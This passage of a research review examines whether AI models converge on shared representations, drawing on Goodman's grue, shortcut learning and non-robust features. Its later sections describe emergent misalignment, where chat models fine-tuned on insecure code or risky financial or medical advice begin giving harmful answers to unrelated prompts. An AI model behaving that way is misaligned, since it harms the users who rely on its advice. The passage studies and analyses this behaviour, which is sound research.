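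How much this matters for privileged categories depends on the learner. A nearest-neighbour learner uses only which items are closest, so it would extend a category similarly in two models that share neighbours. Kernel regression and penalised probes also use the distances themselves, so they might extend it differently in those same models. *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action* (2026) argues that researchers must specify which differences between representations count before they can assess convergence. If they allow any reversible linear transformation, nearly any two representations count as the same when there are at least as many dimensions as test items. If they require distances to match exactly, models of different design will almost never agree.

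### Broad agreement and fine disagreement

Shared neighbours are also weaker evidence of agreement between models than they appear. Among 1,024 pictures, the ten nearest neighbours of a car may just be other vehicles. In *Back into Plato's Cave*, Koepke, Zverev and colleagues (2026) searched for neighbours among up to 15 million pictures and captions. Agreement between the image model DINOv2 and a language model on the ten nearest neighbours fell from 0.135 to 0.008, while pairs of image models and pairs of language models kept scores between 0.35 and 0.62. With so many candidates, the image model may match a car to one in the same pose, and the language model to one of the same make. When the researchers instead counted the nearest 1% of the collection as neighbours, agreement stayed steady.

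So the agreement that Gröger and colleagues call local concerns rather broad categories. *Shared Geometry As A Rosetta Stone* (2026) supports this with a more controlled comparison of image and text models. The models' arrangements of cluster centres agreed much more closely than their arrangements of points inside each cluster. The ten leading principal directions captured most of the agreement.

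Koepke and colleagues found something similar with ImageNet photographs and long captions. The correlation between image and text similarities was 0.75 when they used only the three leading modes of each representation, and 0.55 when they used all the modes. Models of the same kind agreed about the remaining modes, so those modes were not noise. Longer captions helped only up to about 100 to 250 words. When ordering pictures within a single class, agreement between image and text models was 77% to 85% of the agreement between image models, compared with 51% to 58% when ordering all the pictures. This result fits a simple split between broad and fine structure less well.

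The upward trend may also have stalled. Koepke and colleagues tested 55 language models and found that, among recent ones, better scores on reasoning tests no longer came with closer agreement with DINOv2. The trend partly continued for scores on tests closer to plain text prediction.

Evidence from models trained on different languages is more favourable to agreement. *Cross-Lingual Alignment Without Joint Training* (2026) compared models each trained on only one of nine languages. Their representations of matching sentences became steadily more similar as the training text grew from 5 to 1,000 megabytes, while the similarity for shuffled pairs stayed near zero.

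The first step of the argument therefore holds for broad distinctions and mostly fails for fine ones. Even models that differ only in their random seed can generalise very differently from the same task, as Yang and Park's 278 models did. The theory of linear networks fits this pattern. The broadest distinctions have the largest singular values, so every network learns them first, and they account for most of the similarity between items. Saxe and colleagues also prove that two networks trained on the same data must have the same similarities between items if both solve the task with the smallest possible weights. Networks that start from large weights can solve it equally well but end up with different similarities.

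### Dragons and grue

Ramidi and Scharp accept that representations share structure but deny that this reveals the fundamental structure of reality. They distinguish five easily confused claims: that representations share a structure, that the shared part is growing, that it is accurate, that it is becoming more accurate, and that it represents what is fundamental. Evidence for the first two claims does not support the last.

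One of their counterexamples is "dragon". The word lies near "serpent" and "monster" in English text, and the same is true of the Portuguese equivalents, even though dragons don't exist. Another is hot and cold. After one hand has been in warm water and the other in cold, the same lukewarm water feels cold to the first hand and hot to the second. Models may agree about words like these because people's experiences are alike.

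They also use the symmetry between "green" and "grue". Nobody knows whether our everyday words have simple definitions in terms fundamental to reality, and many might need definitions like that of "grue". Even a representation shared by every model could then divide the world into categories that are far from fundamental.

This is a good objection to the claim about fundamental reality, but natural kinds don't have to be fundamental. "Tiger" supports many correct predictions, although it isn't a category in physics. The third step of the argument could therefore still hold if it claimed only that the shared categories are projectible.

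Grue also raises a difficulty for the weaker form. Every model's training data come from before time t, so the data fit "green" and "grue" equally well. If a thousand models all project "green", their agreement shows that they share a bias towards it, but adds no evidence about emeralds first examined after t.

### The same human data

A rival explanation for convergence is that people produced nearly all the data. Ordinary photographs record only the light human eyes detect, with wavelengths of about 380 to 780 nanometres, and photographers usually take them from eye level. Sound recordings cover the range of human hearing. People also choose the subjects of photographs and write the captions. Ramidi and Scharp trace the shared structure to patterns in human experience, and Koepke and colleagues think overlapping internet data would be enough to produce agreement on broad categories. Similar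 training methods may also contribute to convergence.

Structure in the world could still contribute, since human experience is partly a response to it. People write about mountains and trails together because the two occur together. The explanations differ most clearly where human habits don't match the world. Dragons, for example, don't exist, and the shared representation of "dragon" follows human habits. Stereotypes could provide other cases, although several models might share a stereotype because they were trained on the same web pages.

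Data from beyond human culture would be a better test. Ramidi and Scharp review a study by Cichy and colleagues in which human brain activity and recordings from macaque monkeys showed related patterns of similarity among 92 pictures of objects. Monkeys don't learn from human text, but they have eyes and brains much like ours, and people chose the pictures.

Research on smell takes the comparison further from human perception by comparing people's descriptions of odours with the chemistry of the molecules. In a study of thousands of odorous molecules, also reviewed by Ramidi and Scharp, Kumar and colleagues found that chemically similar molecules tended to have similar descriptions, such as "citrus" or "woody". A classifier that used only chemical features predicted the type of description with an AUROC of about 0.7 to 0.8. These human categories, at least, partly follow chemical differences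 that exist whether or not anyone smells the molecules. However, the match is only moderate, and because it concerns only which descriptions people give, it does not show that "citrus" supports correct predictions about anything else.

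## When the privileged category is not the intended one

Models may all learn the same wrong category, so agreement between them doesn't show that they learned the intended one. A network can fit its training data perfectly and still generalise according to a category its trainers didn't intend. One classifier, for example, separated huskies from wolves by the snow in the pictures. Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues (2020), in *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks*, call this *shortcut learning*, where a shortcut is a rule that does well on standard tests but fails under harder conditions.

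### The easier feature wins

A feature's *predictivity* is the share of examples in which it indicates the right label. Its *availability* is how easily a network can extract it from the input. If only predictivity mattered, networks would rely most on the most predictive feature.

In *What shapes feature representations?*, Hermann and Lampinen (2020) trained small networks on 256 strings of 32 zeros and ones. The first half of each string contained an easy feature, which a weighted sum could extract, and the second half contained a hard one, which required an XOR. The hard feature matched the label 90% of the time, but the networks preferred the easy feature even when it matched only 80% of the time. Hermann and Lampinen measured this preference by testing the networks on strings in which one of the two features no longer predicted the label.

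When two features competed, the network favoured the one that a probe could read better before any training. The same was true of pictures in which two properties predicted the label equally well. Networks favoured colour over shape and shape over texture, and probes of an untrained network also read colour best and texture worst.

The gap in predictivity can be much wider. In *Sometimes less is more*, Paren (2026) gave networks five features that were right 60% of the time and one that was always right. If the five err independently, a majority vote among them is right only 68% of the time. Each feature was the parity of a hidden half of its bits, meaning whether the number of ones among them was odd or even. With 8,000 examples, a plain network and a small transformer both fitted the training data almost perfectly, but they struggled to use the perfect feature once it had 10 or more bits,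 or 14 when the weak features had only two bits each. Unlimited fresh examples helped the plain network, while the transformer often did worse. Paren varied the features' complexity and did not measure geometry, so these results don't show what makes a feature available.

Language models have similar biases. *Reinforcement Learning Fine-tuning of Language Models is Biased Towards More Extractable Features* cites work in which GPT-3 was given examples with number labels in its prompt and tended to treat the labels as marking sentiment rather than topic.

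### Is availability a matter of geometry?

The best evidence that the privileged category can differ from the intended one comes from an experiment that stretched an axis. In *On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning*, Hermann, Mobahi and colleagues (2023) gave each example a core feature with a predictivity of 0.9 and a less predictive shortcut feature. They placed each feature along its own random direction in a 100-dimensional space and multiplied the shortcut by a constant. This is the same operation as tripling the corner-colour axis in the cat and dog example, and it changes no labels and destroys no information.

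With a predictivity of 0.85 and 64-fold amplification, the shortcut influenced the networks more than it would influence the best possible classifier. This bias was larger in deeper networks, and linear networks had hardly any. A linear network can compensate for a stretched axis with a smaller weight, and it had 3,200 examples to learn that weight from.

Hermann and colleagues also analysed the kernel of a wide two-layer ReLU network. In their approximation, the feature with the larger product a·μ has more influence, where a is the feature's amplification and μ is the distance from the boundary to each class mean, in standard deviations. A predictivity of 0.9 corresponds to a μ of 1.28, and 0.85 to 1.04, so the less predictive feature has more influence once its amplification exceeds about 1.24 times the other's. The theory predicts the direction of the bias but predicts its size poorly,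 because it assumes very compact classes and simplifies the kernel.

This experiment changed only the scale, so it shows that geometry can cause a shortcut. But it changed the geometry of the *inputs*, and Hermann and colleagues did not measure what happened in the layers between input and answer. Their tests on photographs were less controlled. In pictures of birds pasted onto land or water backgrounds, enlarging the bird or masking parts of the background made networks rely more on the bird, but these edits removed information about the background as well as making it less prominent.

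Lim, Kim and Moon (2026), in *Shortcut Features as Top Eigenfunctions of NTK*, looked for the cause in the network's own kernel. They define the availability of a set of labels as its alignment with the kernel's leading modes, much as task-model alignment does. Their theory covers linear networks and clustered data. Suppose that 95% of the training examples contain a shortcut and form one cluster, and the other 5% form a second. The cluster centres lie 1 unit from the origin at right angles to each other, and both clusters have variance σ² in every direction. The mode for a cluster containing a share π of the data has eigenvalue σ² + π. After training, the network's weight on that mode, ignoring its sign, is

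π / (σ² + π)

The shortcut dominates only when σ² is large, meaning the clusters are spread out. If σ² is 1, the shortcut cluster's weight is 0.49, about ten times the other cluster's 0.05. If σ² is 0.01, the weights are 0.99 and 0.83.

This links shortcuts to leading modes, but it does not separate the effects of geometry from those of frequency, because the eigenvalues depend directly on how common each cluster is. The weights are also those of the best linear fit to the training data, so any learner that found this fit would have the same weights.

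Lim and colleagues then measured availability in ResNet-18, an image network, on the bird pictures and on photographs of celebrities. The shortcut labels aligned better with the kernel than the true labels did. However, the researchers had chosen the shortcut labels by inspecting the network's predictions on test pictures. A kernel that adapts during training may well align with whatever the network learns to predict, so the alignment could be a result of the shortcut rather than its cause. A test on handwritten digits with a patch in one corner partly avoids this problem. Enlarging the patch from 1 pixel to 7 by 7 pixels raised the availability of the shortcut label.

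### Patterns that people cannot see

Adversarial images suggest that networks also use features that people can't see, unlike snow and backgrounds. In a well-known example, adding a pattern too faint for a person to notice made a network classify a picture of a panda as a gibbon with 99.3% confidence.

Ilyas and colleagues found that networks trained only on adversarial images could classify ordinary photographs. The training labels matched the alterations, so a picture that looked like a dog to a person might have the label "cat". The alterations must therefore have contained patterns that really do go with cats. This counts against the assumption, then held by most researchers, that networks misclassify adversarial images because of overfitting, in which a network learns chance patterns in its training set. When Ilyas and colleagues removed these patterns, which they call *non-robust features*,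 from the training pictures, networks became harder to fool but less accurate on ordinary pictures.

Buckner uses these results to reconsider Quine's evolutionary answer to Goodman. Since non-robust features support correct predictions about new pictures, they may be projectible even though they are unnatural to us. If so, a pragmatist like Quine should welcome a science that predicts better by using them.

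Buckner's example is protein folding. In its first prediction contest, AlphaFold beat the best analytical models on 40 of 43 proteins. Buckner supposes, for the sake of argument, that it relied on "interaction fingerprints", patterns that are spread across a whole protein chain and that people cannot grasp. If so, refusing to use them would make the science worse.

There are several objections, some of them Buckner's own:

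- A predictive feature may be an *artefact* of the method. A lens flare in a photograph reliably indicates where a light source is, but nothing in the scene has the flare's shape. Buckner also describes a forest in Germany where sunlight flickering through the trees reliably brought on a visual migraine. The migraine predicted the forest perfectly, but it was not a feature of the forest.
- Some non-robust features may add nothing of their own. Gabriel Goh distinguished "ensembles", in which many individually useless features combine into a useful one, from "containments", which mix a useful feature that people can recognise with a useless one that they cannot. In a containment, the familiar part does all the predicting.
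- The new photographs came from the same collections as the originals. Success on them does not show that the features would still work with a different camera or in a different country.

The artefact objection does not refute Buckner, since an artefact can be projectible within the conditions that produce it. It does count against the further claim that the feature belongs to the object. A feature that humans cannot see is not necessarily an artefact. Birds with a fourth type of colour receptor see real contrasts in plumage that looks uniformly dark to us. Buckner suggests checking whether different learning methods find the same feature, and whether changing the feature changes anything else. Treating the migraine, for example, would not change the trees. The first check is hard to apply because nobody knows which design choices produce which features, so nobody knows which choices to vary.

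Ilyas and colleagues describe non-robust features as part of the data's "geometry", but they are referring to patterns in the pictures, not in a learned representation. Their experiments changed the pictures and labels. They did not rearrange a learned representation while keeping the pictures and labels the same. The results are good evidence that networks extend categories in ways people would not choose, but little evidence that representation geometry is the reason.

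### From bad code to bad advice

Shortcuts usually make a network's category depend on something irrelevant. Fine-tuning can also make a category much broader than intended. In early 2025, Betley and colleagues fine-tuned chat models to write code with security flaws without mentioning them. The models then gave harmful answers to some prompts unrelated to code, such as "I feel bored". This is known as *emergent misalignment*. Later experiments produced it by fine-tuning models on risky financial advice or bad medical advice.

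In December 2025, Betley and colleagues reported a harmless counterpart. They fine-tuned a model to use outdated names for birds, and it began to answer unrelated questions as if it were the 19th century. For example, it named the electric telegraph as a major recent invention.

Both results have the form of Goodman's riddle. Training data that consist entirely of risky financial advice fit the rule "give harmful advice" and the rule "give harmful advice about money and good advice about everything else" equally well. The two rules differ only on questions about other topics, just as "green" and "grue" differ only on emeralds examined after t.

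One proposal is that the broad rule is easier to learn. *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* (Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues, 2026) reports that Soligo and colleagues found the general solution more efficient and more stable than the narrow one. A small example shows how geometry could produce such a difference. Suppose that every question has a first coordinate of 3 and a second coordinate of 1 if it is about money and 0 otherwise. A linear learner with weights u and v must output 1, meaning "harmful", for questions about money, so any weights with 3u + v = 1 will work.

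| Training data | Smallest weights (u, v) | Sum of squared weights | Output for a cooking question |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions about money only | (0.3, 0.1) | 0.1 | 0.9 |
| The same, plus other questions with harmless answers | (0, 1) | 1 | 0 |

If the training data contain only questions about money, the smallest weights that fit them make the answer to a cooking question almost as harmful as the answers about money. The narrow rule requires a sum of squared weights ten times as large, so a learner that prefers small weights will adopt it only if the data rule out the broad rule. If the first coordinate were 0.3 instead of 3, the output for a cooking question would be only about 0.08. On this account, how far the harmful behaviour spreads depends on how much of the representation the two kinds of question share.

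Emergent misalignment could also arise because any further training partly erases the models' earlier training in giving safe answers. Zhang and colleagues fine-tuned models on answers to chemistry questions from an online forum. The most downvoted answers caused more misalignment, but even the most upvoted caused some. Good chemistry answers are not examples of a harmful category, so some of the misalignment may be due to forgetting rather than generalisation.

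### Which answers change

The harm spreads unevenly. Zhang and colleagues used other language models to score the harmlessness of answers from 0 to 100. One model trained on insecure code averaged 83 when replying to "I feel bored", but almost 100 when it had to reply in JSON, a data format. Before that training, it had scored 100 on both.

Zhang and colleagues tried to predict such differences from the representation of each question before the narrow fine-tuning. They measured each representation along 150 random directions and fitted a linear regression from these measurements to the scores the answers received after fine-tuning. On questions left out of the fit, the regression explained 22% to 52% of the variation in harmlessness. For 1,414 everyday questions, the typical error fell from 26.5 points to about 20.

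The representation therefore contains useful information about where the harm will spread. But it also encodes the question's topic and wording, and some questions invite harmful answers from almost any model that lacks safety training. Across these questions, the scores of fine-tuned models correlated on average at about 0.3 with those of the model before any chat training. Comparison with a forecast made from the text alone would help show whether the geometry improves the prediction.

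Zhang and colleagues also measured how fine-tuning moved each question's representation. They reconstructed the movement of the test questions using the 128 main directions in which the training questions had moved. The reconstructed and actual movements had a cosine similarity of about 0.7 to 0.9 at the last position in the question, so fine-tuning had moved both sets of questions in broadly similar ways.

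Reconstruction also tended to be better when, before fine-tuning, more of a test question's representation lay along the main directions of the training questions. In a fitted curve, this overlap accounted for 84% of the variation at layer 32 of 64, compared with 3% for overlap with random directions. At the last layer it accounted for only 26%. Random directions are a weak control, because ordinary questions of any kind may share their main directions. The main directions of an unrelated set of questions would be a better control.

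The two-coordinate example predicts this pattern, but the evidence is correlational and comes from three combinations of model and data, all using Qwen models. It also links overlap to similar movement, not to harmful answers. No one in this study changed the overlap to see whether the harm spread less.

### Traces in unrelated text

If fine-tuning moves a coordinate that all text shares, the change should appear even in text unrelated to the training topic. Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025) found this in *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*. They ran 10,000 pieces of ordinary text through models before and after narrow fine-tuning, averaged the difference in representation at each of the first five positions, and translated these differences into words. Between 20% and 80% of the top 20 words were relevant to the fine-tuning topic.

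Minder and colleagues added the difference back into a model fine-tuned on risky financial advice while it wrote. Asked for a joke about a barista and a quantum physicist, the model wrote about tripling the risk and high-growth stocks. They also gave the results to an AI agent that had to work out what a model's fine-tuning had been about. They tested the agent on 33 models, six of which had emergent misalignment. It identified at least the general subject for 91% of the 33, compared with 39% for the best agent without those results.

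Minder and colleagues also ran a causal test on three models trained on false facts. They replaced each fine-tuned model's value along the difference direction with the original model's value. This worsened predictions of the fine-tuning text in all three models and improved predictions of unrelated text in two. The results suggest that the models had learned a constant push towards the fine-tuning topic, which helps on narrow data because every example shares that topic.

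Mixing unrelated text into the training data weakened the traces, which fits the second row of the table. Even one unrelated text for every ten fine-tuning examples clearly weakened them, though one model then also learned the false facts less well. Ordinary chat training, which covers many topics, left little or no trace.

These findings show that narrow training moves the representation of nearly everything, but not that this movement causes emergent misalignment. A model could carry a readable trace of finance in its representation of every sentence and still answer questions about cooking sensibly. The replacement test measured how well a model predicts text, not whether it gives harmful advice, and Minder and colleagues did not run it on the misaligned models.

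### Missing categories and outcompeted ones

When a network generalises by the wrong category, its representation may lack the intended category, or may contain it but favour the other. Training a new probe on examples where the two categories disagree can distinguish these cases. If the probe then predicts the intended category correctly on further examples, the representation already contained it.

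When Hermann and Lampinen's networks relied on the easy feature, a probe on the last hidden layer could barely decode the hard one, and a non-linear classifier did little better. Probes could still decode single bits of the input with about 80% accuracy, so the network had kept some of the information needed to compute the hard feature but had not combined it. Training can also make a category harder to decode than it was at the start. This happened to shape in some layers when colour and shape both predicted the label perfectly.

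Lampinen, Chan and Hermann (2024) produced the second problem in *Learned feature representations are biased by complexity, learning order, position, and more* by training a network to report two features at once. The easy feature was the value of a single input, and the hard one was whether the sum of four other inputs was odd. The network learned both perfectly, but the easy feature accounted for far more of the variation in the last hidden layer. Along the first two principal components, that layer's representations formed two clusters that differed only in the easy feature. Learning the hard feature made the easy one even more dominant. Training on the hard feature first narrowed the gap but did not close it.

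The hard category is linearly readable in such a representation, but it lies along directions with little variance. Kernel theory therefore predicts that a new learner will need more examples to pick it up. Consistent with this, classifiers that Lampinen and colleagues trained on these representations favoured the easy feature. Truth probes that reverse on negated statements in early layers have the same problem, because truth is readable in those layers but association varies more.

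Networks that rely on shortcuts in photographs often still represent the intended category too. Hermann and colleagues cite a finding by Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson that retraining only the last layer can be enough to stop a network relying on a shortcut. That would be impossible if the earlier layers had discarded the intended category. Emergent misalignment is probably a similar case, because a chat model can easily distinguish questions about money from questions about cooking.

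The remedy depends on whether the layer already represents the intended category. If it does, a few examples in which the background doesn't match the bird may be enough, as may removing the unwanted direction by concept ablation. If it doesn't, neither will help a probe on the frozen layer. The network must first learn the category, which requires retraining its earlier layers on data in which the shortcut no longer works.
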